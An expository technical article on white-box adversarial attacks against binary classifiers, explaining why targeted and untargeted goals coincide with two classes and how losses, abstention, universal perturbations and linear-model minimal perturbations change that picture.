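# Untargeted White-Box Attacks on Binary Classifiers, and What Changes with More Classes

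## What a white-box attack on a two-class model is

A binary classifier sorts each input into one of two classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. In a white-box attack, an attacker who knows the model completely, including its architecture, trained parameters and any defence built around it, computes a small change to an input that makes the model misclassify it. The attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one. With two classes, these goals are the same because each input has only one wrong label. Researchers run these attacks mainly to measure robustness, which is how well a model keeps answering correctly when someone is trying to make it fail.

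A spam filter is an example of a two-class model. It turns an email into a list of numbers, such as how often each word occurs, and uses them to compute a score that is higher for mail that looks more like spam. If the score exceeds a threshold, the filter blocks the email. In the simplest filters, the score is a weighted sum with one weight per word. Suppose the threshold is 3 and a spam email scores 4.2. If the word "invoice" has a weight of −1.5, the spammer can add it once to lower the score to 2.7 and reach the inbox. The margin is how far the score is on the correct side of the threshold, here 1.2 before the change and −0.3 after it. A negative margin means the filter has made an error. Emails that score exactly 3 form the decision boundary, the surface the spammer has to cross.

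Spam filtering is also where the subject began. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described it as a game in which a spammer with complete information about the filter looks for the easiest set of changes that gets a spam email classified as innocent. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the complete information unrealistic and showed that a spammer who can only submit test messages could still find easy changes that get spam past a linear filter. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, brought neural networks into the subject and gave the altered inputs their usual name, adversarial examples. One of their demonstrations fooled a two-class model that recognised cars. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) reports that linear classifiers have the same problem, though many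 readers took it for a flaw specific to deep networks. According to Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, two groups arrived at gradient-based attacks for different reasons. Security researchers wanted to evade detectors, while Szegedy's group wanted to see what a network attends to. Szegedy's group expected the smallest label-changing edit to visibly alter the object or its background, but the edits they found were almost imperceptible.

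### One score or two logits

Neural networks express a two-class decision in one of two forms. A network with a single output produces one score $s$, and the sigmoid function turns it into a probability of spam:

$$p_{\text{spam}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

A network with two outputs produces a raw score, or logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns the pair into probabilities:

$$p_{\text{spam}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{spam}}}}{e^{z_{\text{spam}}}+e^{z_{\text{ok}}}}$$

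Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax probability of spam by $e^{z_{\text{spam}}}$ gives the sigmoid of $z_{\text{spam}}-z_{\text{ok}}$. The difference between the two logits is therefore the single score $s$, and a one-output model can be given two logits by using $0$ for legitimate and $s$ for spam. Other pairs work too, because adding the same number to both logits doesn't change the probabilities. For example, logits of 3.2 for spam and 1.2 for legitimate give a spam probability of about 88%, and so do 2 and 0. The margin $m$ is the true class's logit minus the other class's, so it is $s$ for a spam email and $-s$ for a legitimate one.

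So far the boundary has been at a probability of one half, but real filters often use a different threshold. An operator who wants to avoid losing legitimate mail might block only above 90%, which corresponds to a score of about 2.2, and the 88% email then passes without an attack. The margin has to be measured from the threshold in use, or the attack will aim at the wrong boundary. Dalvi and colleagues define their "gap" this way, as the email's log-odds of being spam minus a threshold determined by how serious each of the two kinds of mistake is.

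### What to fix before attacking

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) use "threat model" to mean a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivial to refute.

Biggio and Roli's perfect-knowledge attacker knows the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and its objective, and the trained parameters. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) also lists test-time randomness, where an attacker might know the actual random values or only their distribution. Carlini and colleagues let a defender keep a secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system, much as cryptographers publish an algorithm but keep its keys secret. A defender may therefore withhold random values drawn afresh for each input,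 as long as the attacker knows their distribution, but not a fixed vector added to every output, which an attacker can recover by subtraction.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) counts an untargeted attack as successful when $C(x') \neq y$ and a targeted one when $C(x') = y^*$, where $C$ is the label the model gives, $x'$ the altered input, $y$ the true label and $y^*$ the label the attacker wants. For a two-class model, which inputs the attacker may alter matters more than this distinction. Dalvi's spammer alters only spam and has no interest in getting legitimate mail blocked. Accuracy averaged over attacked emails of both kinds therefore measures something different from accuracy on attacked spam alone.

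The norm measures the size of the change to the input, and the perturbation budget, written epsilon, is the largest size allowed. The l1 norm adds up the absolute changes, the l2 norm is the Euclidean length, and the l-infinity norm is the largest single change. In a grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels (784 in all) with values from 0 to 1, shifting every pixel by 0.01 is a change of 0.01 in l-infinity, 0.28 in l2 and 7.84 in l1, while shifting one pixel by 0.28 is a change of 0.28 in all three. A budget is therefore meaningless without its norm. The choice of norm also affects how the attack looks. Biggio and Roli describe l2 and l-infinity attacks on images as a faint blur over all the pixels, and l1 attacks as salt-and-pepper noise on a few. Lowd and Meek measured changes to an email with a weighted l1 distance, because deleting the product's name hurts a spammer more than deleting most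 other words.

An evaluator also has to keep the input's values within their valid range, which for pixels is 0 to 1 (or 0 to 255). Otherwise, an attack may succeed only by using values that no image file could store. A similar constraint can keep part of an input unchanged, such as the background of a photograph.

Small-norm budgets are a crude stand-in for what real attackers do, as Carlini and colleagues concede. They defend the practice by arguing that a model that fails under such a narrow threat model will almost certainly fail under a realistic one. But a good score under an l2 budget is not reliable evidence of how the model will handle a spammer who rewrites the whole message.

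### Why the attacker gets to know everything

Lowd and Meek were right that spammers rarely hold a copy of the filter. So why measure against an attacker who does?

Researchers test defences against white-box attackers mostly because a defence that works only while its design is secret has not been shown to be robust. Security engineers call the assumption that the enemy knows the system Kerckhoffs' principle, after an 1883 work. Carlini and colleagues add that a defence robust to white-box attackers is also robust to attackers who know less, but the reverse does not follow. Biggio and Roli describe a case from 2013 in which a malware detector looked nearly immune only because the attack used against it suited linear models and the detector was nonlinear.

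White-box testing also has a statistical advantage, because random testing is unlikely to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching it. An attacker with white-box access can compute where the model is weak and target those weaknesses directly. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) says that white-box evaluation has become the most common kind because it permits the strongest attacks, and that the open release of models and defences made it practical. A white-box result measures the model, but predicting how often real spammers will get through would also require facts about the spammers.

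### Two ways to pose the problem

Write $x$ for the original input and $\delta$ for the change, so that $x' = x + \delta$. One standard form fixes a budget and looks for the most damaging change inside it:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon, \quad 0 \le x+\delta \le 1$$

The other, the minimum-norm form, fixes no budget and looks for the smallest change that causes an error:

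$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x+\delta) \neq y, \quad 0 \le x+\delta \le 1$$

The subscript $p$ stands for the chosen norm. $L$ is a surrogate loss, a smooth function that replaces the yes-or-no question of whether the model errs. The attack needs one because the yes-or-no answer is flat almost everywhere: nudge a confidently blocked email slightly and the filter still blocks it, which tells the attacker nothing about which way to go. The usual surrogate is cross-entropy, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. With two classes it depends only on the margin:

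$$L = \ln\left(1+e^{-m}\right)$$

The loss is about 0.13 at a margin of 2, 0.69 on the boundary, and 2.13 at a margin of −2. For any single input, raising the loss is therefore the same as lowering the margin.

To raise the loss, the attacker uses its gradient with respect to the input. The gradient is a list with one number per input feature, and each number is the rate at which the loss would change if that feature increased slightly. Together, these numbers give the direction in which the loss increases fastest. For a neural network, the attacker computes the gradient with the same kind of backward pass used in training, but keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input. The attacker can do this calculation because they have full knowledge of the model.

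An exact answer to the minimum-norm form also settles the budget form for every budget. If $r(x)$ is the size of the smallest change that causes an error on $x$, an attack with budget $\epsilon$ can succeed when $\epsilon$ is larger than $r(x)$ and cannot when it is smaller. With two classes the constraint is also unusually simple, because the attacker only has to reach the boundary between the classes and then add a small extra step (Chan, 2020, *Min-Distance Attacks*). Dalvi's spammer was already solving a similar problem, but he minimized the total price of his edits instead of a norm. He also had a budget, since he gave up whenever the cheapest disguise cost more than getting through was worth.

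Biggio and Roli object to treating the smallest change as the natural goal of an attack. Minimal changes suit a study of how sensitive a model is, but a real attacker with a budget that limits the size of the change will use all of it to get misclassified with as much confidence as possible. For a security assessment, they recommend attacking at increasing budgets and plotting accuracy against budget. The ranking of two models can reverse as the budget grows, because the one that is more accurate on clean inputs may lose accuracy faster.

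Two figures summarise the outcome at a given budget. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Attack success rate is the share of initially correct inputs for which the attack reaches its goal. If a filter gets 950 of 1,000 emails right and an attack flips 380 of those, the success rate is 40% and the robust accuracy is 57%. The 50 emails that the filter got wrong before the attack lower robust accuracy but are excluded from the success rate, so a poor classifier can have both a low attack success rate and poor robust accuracy.

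Both figures depend on how thoroughly someone searched for errors. Carlini and colleagues note that the exact worst case is usually intractable to compute. If an attack finds 380 errors, the true number is at least 380. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value.

### Three meanings of "adversarial example"

Researchers use three different tests for whether an altered input counts as an adversarial example. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted them by what the model's new answer $C(x')$ gets compared with. Writing $y(x)$ for the true label of an input:

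- Prediction change: $C(x') \neq C(x)$. The model's answer differs from its earlier answer.
- Error region: $C(x') \neq y(x')$. The answer is wrong for the new input.
- Corrupted instance: $C(x') \neq y(x)$. The answer is wrong for the original input.

The three tests agree if the model classified the original correctly and the change was too small to alter the true label. If either condition fails, they can disagree. Suppose a spammer deletes the whole sales pitch from an email and the filter lets the remainder through. The filter is right about the new email, so it is not an error-region example, but it counts as a successful attack under the other two tests. A classifier that is always right has no error-region examples, by definition, but may still have many of the other kinds.

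Diochnos and colleagues show how wide the gap between changing a prediction and causing an error can get, using a simple binary classifier that outputs yes only if every feature on a list is present. The inputs are random strings of zeros and ones, and an attacker changes them by flipping bits. Suppose the classifier has learned a list of 100 features while the true rule needs only 2. By their formulas, the attacker must flip about 50 bits on average to change the classifier's prediction, but no more than 3 on average to reach an input that it misclassifies. The classifier looks robust under the prediction-change test because it almost always outputs no, even when the correct answer is yes.

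The error-region test is therefore the best justified in principle, and Diochnos and colleagues recommend it. But it needs a true label for every altered input, which is usually unavailable. For that reason, *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) uses the corrupted-instance test, as does the definition of robust accuracy above. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, consider the three tests nearly equivalent in practice when the model is accurate and the changes are small.

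If a two-class model misclassifies an input before the attack, any change in its prediction makes it correct, because the only other label is the true one. An evaluation that counts changed predictions over the whole test set will count these corrections as successful attacks. Counting only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack excludes them.

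## Why any error and a chosen error are the same goal with two classes

Suppose a classifier can give only two answers: $y$, the true label of an input, and $t$, the other label. An altered input $x'$ then gets a wrong answer exactly when it gets the answer $t$:

$$\{x' : C(x') \neq y\} = \{x' : C(x') = t\}$$

The left side is the set of inputs that count as a success for an untargeted attack, and the right side is the set that count for an attack targeted at $t$. Because the sets are equal, the smallest change that reaches one also reaches the other under any norm, so both goals need the same minimum budget. Any batch of altered inputs also has the same success rate under both goals.

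The proof uses only the definitions and two assumptions, that the model always outputs one of the two labels and that both goals refer to the same true label. Published definitions sometimes break the second assumption. In *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), the formula for an untargeted attack is the prediction-change test, while the definition of a targeted attack refers to the true label. The two goals then differ on inputs that the model already misclassifies, which is another reason to count only inputs that it initially classifies correctly.

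Several surveys state the equivalence in passing. *Adversarial Examples* (2017) calls targeted and untargeted attacks equivalent for binary classification. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) explains that lowering the probability of the current class raises the probability of the only other one. Li, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Security Matters*, observe that network security tasks such as intrusion detection are mostly binary, so the target is implied.

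In face recognition, *Adversarial Examples* distinguishes dodging, where someone wants the system to mistake them for anyone else, from impersonation, where they want to pass as a particular authorised user. If the system has only two labels, authorised and unauthorised, an intruder can be misclassified only as authorised, so dodging and impersonation become the same goal.

"Targeted" also has an older meaning that can cause confusion. Li and colleagues point out that an earlier security taxonomy used it for attacks on particular inputs, as opposed to indiscriminate attacks on any input. This distinction is unrelated to the number of labels. It separates a spammer who needs one specific email delivered from one who needs any of a thousand to get through.

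### Three losses, one direction

Two attacks with the same goal could still search differently if they use different surrogate losses. An attacker could raise the cross-entropy of the true label, lower the cross-entropy of the wrong label, or lower the margin directly. The comparison below follows from the definitions and does not come from a published paper.

With $m = z_y - z_t$, the probability of the true class is $p_y = 1/(1+e^{-m})$, and the cross-entropies of the two labels are

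$$L_y = \ln(1+e^{-m}), \qquad L_t = \ln(1+e^{m}).$$

Differentiating with respect to the input gives

$$\nabla L_y = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla m, \qquad \nabla L_t = p_y\,\nabla m.$$

To raise $L_y$, the attacker moves along its gradient. To lower $L_t$, the attacker moves against its gradient. Both moves go in the direction $-\nabla m$, which is also the direction that lowers the margin fastest. The only difference is the positive number in front, which sets the length of the step:

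| Margin $m$ | Raising $L_y$: factor $1-p_y$ | Lowering $L_t$: factor $p_y$ | Lowering $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.99995 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 1 |
| −10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 1 |

The factor for $L_t$ is $e^m$ times the factor for $L_y$. At a margin of 10, a plain gradient step on the wrong label's loss is therefore about 22,000 times as long as one on the true label's loss. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) derives the same two factors for a linear two-class model, where the gradient of the score is the list of weights.

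Many attacks discard the gradient's length anyway. An attack with an l-infinity budget usually takes sign steps, which move every feature by the same amount and use only the sign of its gradient. An attack with an l2 budget usually divides the gradient by its length and then takes a step of fixed size. Multiplying a gradient by a positive number changes neither its signs nor its direction, so all three losses give identical steps in exact arithmetic (on a computer, rounding can turn the tiny factor into zero). For example, according to *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023), the best l-infinity attack on logistic regression, the simplest linear two-class model, shifts each feature by the full budget, in a direction that depends only on the label and the sign of that feature's weight, not on the model's confidence.

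The match also holds for multi-step attacks. If two runs start at the same point and take the same first step, they compute their second gradient at the same point, so their second steps match too, and so on. This is true even of Auto-PGD, an attack that adjusts its own step size, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Auto-PGD halves its step when progress stalls, and its test for stalling depends on whether the loss has improved, not on how much. With two classes, $L_y$ goes up exactly when $m$ and $L_t$ go down, so all three losses trigger the halvings at the same steps, and the attack visits the same points whichever loss it uses.

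The choice of loss can still matter when an attack uses the raw length of the gradient. For example, a plain gradient step on $L_y$ barely moves a confidently classified input. The early attack by Szegedy's group, as Li and colleagues describe it, minimises the sum of a loss and a weighted penalty on the squared size of the change. If an attacker swaps the loss but keeps the same weight, the balance between the two terms shifts and the search may end at a different change. The attack also searches over different weights, which can compensate.

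When there are two classes, switching between these losses adds no diversity to an evaluation. Croce and Hein blame some poor evaluations on a lack of diversity among attacks, and their AutoAttack suite combines two losses with two further attacks, one of them gradient-free. On a two-class model, three sign-step attacks that differ only in these losses are the same attack run three times, so their agreement is not extra evidence of robustness. New starting points or a gradient-free method would add diversity. If the three runs share their starting points and still disagree, the likely cause is rounding or a bug.

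### What a third class changes

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (2021) illustrates the two goals with classes A, B and C. An untargeted attack on an input from A succeeds if the model answers B or C, while a targeted attack has to produce the one that the attacker chose. The losses separate as well. Croce and Hein give the gradient of cross-entropy for any number of classes, and because the probabilities add up to 1, it can be rearranged as

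$$\nabla L_y = -\sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla (z_y - z_i).$$

With more than two classes, each rival class has its own margin. Cross-entropy weights each rival by its probability, while the margin loss uses only the rival with the highest logit. If the changes to the input that favor each rival differ, the gradients of the two losses can point in different directions.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. A linear model gives the true class a probability of 50%, rival A 30% and rival B 20%, so the margins are 0.51 over A and 0.92 over B. Raising the first of the input's two features by one unit raises the margin over A by 1 and lowers the margin over B by 2. Raising the second by one unit raises both margins by 1. The attacker may change each feature by up to 0.28.

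Lowering both features by 0.28 brings the margin over A to −0.05, which is an error. An attack using the margin loss finds this point directly. The cross-entropy there is 0.86, but it reaches 0.93 if the attacker instead raises the first feature and lowers the second. That change leaves margins of 0.51 over A and 0.08 over B, so the model still answers correctly. An attack that maximised cross-entropy perfectly would therefore miss the error. This can't happen with two classes, because the point with the highest cross-entropy is also the point with the lowest margin.

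The losses also perform differently on models with many classes. Croce and Hein ran Auto-PGD on 43 models trained for l-infinity robustness. Average robust accuracy, which is lower when the attack is stronger, was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss, and 48.53% with a rescaled margin loss that uses the third-highest logit and so can't be computed with only two classes. Part of the gap comes from vanishing gradients in some of these models, which can weaken cross-entropy attacks with any number of classes, rather than from how the losses weight rival classes. For models trained for l2 robustness, the choice of loss made only a marginal difference.

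### Which way the error goes

Each input to a two-class model has only one possible wrong label, but errors across a test set can go in two directions. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) uses intrusion detection as its example. A false-negative attack makes the system classify a real intruder as harmless, while a false-positive attack makes it classify harmless activity as an intrusion, which might lead it to delete important information.

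A single untargeted success rate combines both directions of error. Suppose a filter correctly classifies 500 spam and 500 legitimate emails, and an attack flips the labels of 300 of the spam emails and 100 of the legitimate ones. The overall success rate is 40%, but the rate is 60% for spam and 20% for legitimate mail. Someone who reports an attack on this filter with "legitimate" as the target class will probably attack only the spam and report 60%, which is higher than 40% only because the legitimate emails were left out.

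The direction also affects what anyone can prove about a model. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, designed two-class models for cases where attackers push in only one direction, such as from spam to not spam. They wanted certificates for the spam class, meaning proofs that no change below a given size can alter the model's answer. In the simplest version of their design, the score $g$ is a convex function of the input and is positive for spam. A convex function never falls below its tangent plane, so the slope at $x$ limits how quickly the score can drop as the input moves away. For an input classified as spam, the answer cannot change while

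$$\|\delta\|_p < \frac{g(x)}{\|\nabla g(x)\|_{p,*}},$$

where the star marks the dual norm, which is l1 for an l-infinity budget and l2 for an l2 budget. A tangent plane puts no ceiling on a convex function, so the same argument proves nothing about legitimate emails that an attacker wants blocked.

One-directional robustness is also easy to achieve by sacrificing accuracy on the other class. Pfrommer and colleagues note that shifting the threshold far enough makes the model classify everything as spam, which gives it unlimited certified robustness on spam and zero accuracy on legitimate mail. To compare models fairly, they set each model's threshold so that its ordinary accuracy is equal on the two classes.

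### How confident the error has to be

An attacker may want the classifier to be confident in its error. If a company reviews doubtful emails by hand, for example, a spammer needs the filter to be confident that the spam is legitimate. With two classes, this means a margin of $-\kappa$ or lower, where $\kappa$ is the lead the attacker requires for the wrong label. *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples* (2021) reports results for the Carlini–Wagner attack at $\kappa = 0$, where any error is enough, and at $\kappa = 40$.

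If the attacker also wants the classifier to be confident in the wrong label, the smallest successful change is larger. In the earlier spam example, adding "invoice" once took the margin from 1.2 to −0.3. If the score works as a logit, the filter then gives "legitimate" a probability of 57%. Reaching 90% requires a margin of about −2.2, so the spammer has to add the word three times.

With two classes, targeted and untargeted goals are still equivalent as long as they require the same confidence. If the true class has a probability of at most 10%, the other class has at least 90%. With three classes, the other two could have 45% each, so neither would reach 90%.

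The choice of loss matters again if the attacker takes plain gradient steps. Once the wrong label is well ahead, the factor for lowering $L_t$ becomes tiny, as the bottom row of the table shows, while the factor for raising $L_y$ approaches 1. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) describes the first effect in targeted attacks on many-class models, where the target's lead grows quickly and then levels off. An attacker who uses plain steps and wants high confidence in the wrong label is better off raising $L_y$ or lowering the margin directly.

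### Models that can abstain

The proof assumed that the model always picks one of the two labels. Some models can decline to answer, for instance by passing a doubtful email to a person. "Not $y$" then includes abstentions as well as $t$, so the two goals are no longer the same.

Suppose a filter abstains whenever neither label reaches 90%, which corresponds to margins between −2.2 and 2.2. A spam email starts with a margin of 4. The spammer has to lower it by 1.8 to stop the filter from blocking the email, but by 6.2 to make the filter accept it. The gradient points the same way in both cases.

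An evaluator therefore has to decide whether an abstention counts as a failure. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, count it as a failure on ordinary inputs, because the model hasn't classified the input, but not on attacked inputs, because the model has avoided a wrong answer. They prove that under these definitions, enlarging the region where a two-class model abstains always raises the error on ordinary inputs and lowers the error on attacked inputs, which reaches zero if the model abstains on everything.

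*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) shows how much the counting rule can change a result. On images of handwritten digits, with an l-infinity budget of 0.4, CCAT, a defence that rejects low-confidence inputs, had a robust accuracy of 75.50% when rejecting an altered image didn't count as an error. But for 99.30% of the test images, CCAT rejected some altered version that changed no pixel by more than 0.02. If rejections counted as errors, its robust accuracy would be at most 0.70%, even with a budget of 0.02. The task has ten classes, but the same can happen with two.

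Abstaining can still help. Chen and colleagues consider a two-class model that abstains on every input within half the attack budget of the decision boundary, and they assume no penalty for rejecting altered inputs. To cause an error, the attacker has to cross the boundary and then get past the abstaining band on the far side, which uses up half the budget. Chen and colleagues prove that the model's error under the full budget is therefore no higher than the original model's error under half the budget. The guarantee is weaker if rejecting slightly altered inputs is penalized, so they recommend plotting robust accuracy against the size of change below which a rejection counts as an error.

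Another option is to fix coverage, the share of inputs that the model answers. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) measures error under attack at a fixed coverage, so a model can't improve its score just by abstaining more.

### One change for many inputs

So far, the attacker has computed a separate change for each input. A universal perturbation is a single change that the attacker adds to every input, and *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) defines it as one that causes errors on a large fraction of them. For a universal perturbation, causing as many errors as possible and sending every input to class 1 are different goals even with two classes. The first requires moving class 0 inputs to class 1 and class 1 inputs to class 0, while the second requires moving only the class 0 inputs.

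A universal perturbation adds the same change to every email, which shifts every score in a linear model by the same amount. A shift that gets spam classified as legitimate therefore also moves legitimate emails further from the boundary. If a test set has equal numbers of each class, all correctly classified at the start, the perturbation can flip the classification of at most half the emails. This limit doesn't apply to a neural network, because the effect of a change depends on the input.

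Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, tested both goals on networks that classify chest X-rays as normal or pneumonia. Their test set had 270 images of each class. For the any-error goal, they allowed a perturbation of up to 4% of the average image's l2 norm and measured the share of predictions that changed. It was 81.7% on Inception V3, so the same perturbation changed predictions in both directions. On VGG16 and VGG19, it was only 49.8% and 49.3%. Under attack, VGG16 classified most images as pneumonia and VGG19 classified most as normal. Koga and Takemoto (2021), in *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification*, later found the same limit of about 50% on VGG16 and ResNet50 with an attack that used only the models' outputs.

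For the one-class goal, Hirano and colleagues used changes half as large and reached success rates of 92% to 98%. These rates are not comparable with the any-error rate of 50%, because the one-class rate counts every image that ends up in the chosen class, including those that were there already, so it starts at about 50% with no attack. On VGG16, the perturbation aimed at pneumonia scored 95.0%, or 513 of the 540 images. If all 270 pneumonia images kept their label, the attack flipped 243 normal images, which is 45% of the test set. A one-class rate of 95% and an any-error rate near 50% can therefore describe almost the same outcome.

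The two losses also stop being equivalent for universal perturbations. The attacker sums gradients over many inputs, and the factors $1-p_y$ and $p_y$ vary between inputs, so they no longer cancel. Raising $L_y$ gives most weight to inputs that the model already gets wrong or nearly wrong, while lowering $L_t$ gives most weight to those it classifies correctly and confidently. Trying both losses can therefore be worthwhile, even with two classes.

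Misreading these rates can make a failed defence look like a partial success. Hirano and colleagues retrained Inception V3 on altered X-rays for five rounds and attacked it again after each. The any-error rate fell from 81.7% to 46.7%, but by the fifth round the model classified most attacked images as normal and so missed most of the pneumonia. The success rate of the attack aimed at pneumonia fell from about 95% to about 50%, and in that case the model did return to classifying most images correctly.

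## Finding the smallest change exactly for a linear model

For a linear model, a short formula gives the smallest change that causes an error. Few other models have such a formula. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. According to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), finding an exact answer requires a prohibitive amount of computation for large neural networks with standard training.

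A linear model's score is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant:

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$$

The model predicts one class if $f(x)$ is positive and the other if it is negative. The constant $b$ sets the threshold, so a spam filter that blocks messages with a weighted sum above 3 has $b = -3$. The decision boundary, where $f(x) = 0$, is a straight line for two features, a plane for three, and a hyperplane for more.

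Several standard models have this form. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) treats logistic and probit regression as one kind of classifier with different link functions, which turn the score into a probability. A link function never falls as the score rises, so swapping one for another does not move a boundary at $f(x) = 0$.

### How much score a change can buy

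Adding $\delta$ to the input changes the score by exactly $w \cdot \delta$, whatever the input was. To reach the boundary, the attacker therefore needs a change with $w \cdot \delta = -f(x)$ and wants the smallest one. That depends on how far a change of size 1 can move the score, which is called the dual norm of $w$:

$$\|w\|_* = \max_{\|v\| \le 1} w \cdot v$$

A change of size $r$ can move the score by at most $r\,\|w\|_*$. Reaching the boundary therefore takes a change of size at least $|f(x)|/\|w\|_*$, and that size is enough in the best direction. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, prove the formula for the whole family of norms that includes l1, l2 and l-infinity.

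The best direction depends on what the norm charges for:

- **l2.** The dual norm is l2 again, and the best change runs straight along $w$. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, describe it as the perpendicular from the input to the boundary.
- **l-infinity.** Only the largest single change counts, so once one feature has moved, moving the others by the same amount is free. The attacker moves them all, each in the direction that helps, and the dual norm is the l1 norm of $w$.
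- **l1.** Every unit of change costs the same on any feature, so the attacker spends it all on the feature with the largest weight. The dual norm is the size of that weight.

| Norm | Distance to the boundary | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| l2 | $\lvert f(x)\rvert / \lVert w\rVert_2$ | $-f(x)\,w / \lVert w\rVert_2^2$ |
| l-infinity | $\lvert f(x)\rvert / \lVert w\rVert_1$ | $-f(x)\,\mathrm{sign}(w) / \lVert w\rVert_1$ |
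| l1 | $\lvert f(x)\rvert / \lVert w\rVert_\infty$ | $-f(x)/w_k$ on the feature $k$ with the largest weight, 0 on the rest |

This result also has a geometric explanation, which Franceschi and colleagues use in their proof. Imagine a ball around the input that grows until it touches the boundary. In l-infinity the ball is a cube, and a flat surface first touches a cube at a corner, where every feature has changed by the same amount. In l1 the ball's corners lie on the axes, where only one feature has changed.

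### An example with two features

Take $w = (3, 4)$ and an input with a score of 5. The l2 norm of $w$ is 5, its l1 norm is 7 and its largest entry is 4, so the distances are 1 in l2, 5/7 (about 0.71) in l-infinity and 5/4 in l1. Each of the three changes below lowers the score by exactly 5, and each is the smallest in its own norm only:

| Change | Size in l2 | Size in l-infinity | Size in l1 |
|---|---|---|---|
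| (−0.6, −0.8) | **1** | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| (−5/7, −5/7) | 1.01 | **0.71** | 1.43 |
| (0, −1.25) | 1.25 | 1.25 | **1.25** |

These changes land on the boundary, and any further step in the same direction makes the model misclassify the input. An attacker who wants the wrong label to lead by $\kappa$ replaces $|f(x)|$ with $|f(x)| + \kappa$. For 90% confidence in the wrong label, $\kappa$ is about 2.2, and the l2 distance rises from 1 to 1.44.

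An input can have a high score and still be close to the boundary. Doubling the weights and the constant gives $w = (6, 8)$ and a score of 10, and raises the model's probability for its answer from 99.3% to 99.995%. But the boundary hasn't moved, and the l2 distance to it is still 1. Comparing two models by average confidence or average logit margin can therefore rank their robustness wrongly.

The word "margin" can be confusing here because work on support vector machines, a family of classifiers that includes linear ones, uses it for a distance. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) defines the margin of a linear classifier as the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. Under that definition, the linear classifier with the largest margin in a given norm is also the most robust in that norm, measured by the training point that is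 easiest to flip.

### When the inputs have limits

Suppose both features must stay between 0 and 1. Let the input be $(1, 0.6)$ and $b = -0.4$, which gives the same score of 5. The l2 change from the example would take the second feature to −0.2, which isn't allowed. The attacker can lower it by only 0.6, which takes 2.4 off the score. To remove the other 2.6, the attacker must lower the first feature by 2.6/3, or about 0.87.

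The smallest valid change is therefore (−0.87, −0.6). It is the same for all three norms because, once the second feature reaches its limit, only the first can make up the rest. Its size is 1.05 in l2, 0.87 in l-infinity and 1.47 in l1, so the limits make every distance larger.

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) solve this problem exactly for any number of features in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*. The attacker moves the features until the score is zero, stopping any feature that reaches its limit. In l2, the features move in proportion to their weights. In l-infinity, they move by equal amounts. In l1, they move one at a time, starting with the largest weight. Most of the computation is sorting the features, so even an image with millions of pixels takes little time.

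Sometimes no valid change can flip the label. If the first feature in the example started at 0.8 and $b$ were 0.2, the score would still be 5, but lowering both features to zero would reduce it by only 4.8. The model would then give every valid input the same label, so no attack could succeed, whatever its budget.

Hein and Andriushchenko point out that the main attacks of the time ignored the limits while computing the change, then clipped the result into the valid range. In l2, this can miss errors. With a budget of 1.1, the best change without limits is (−0.66, −0.88), which clipping turns into (−0.66, −0.6). The score is still 0.62, so the attack fails, even though the valid change of size 1.05 fits the budget. An evaluator who relied on the clipped attack would count this input as robust.

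For a linear model with an l-infinity budget, clipping the worst-case perturbation to the valid range still gives the most damaging valid change. The budget limits each feature separately, and each feature contributes separately to the score, so the attack does the most damage by moving each one as far as both the budget and its valid range allow.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the fast gradient sign method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It is a single sign step that uses the full budget:

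$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

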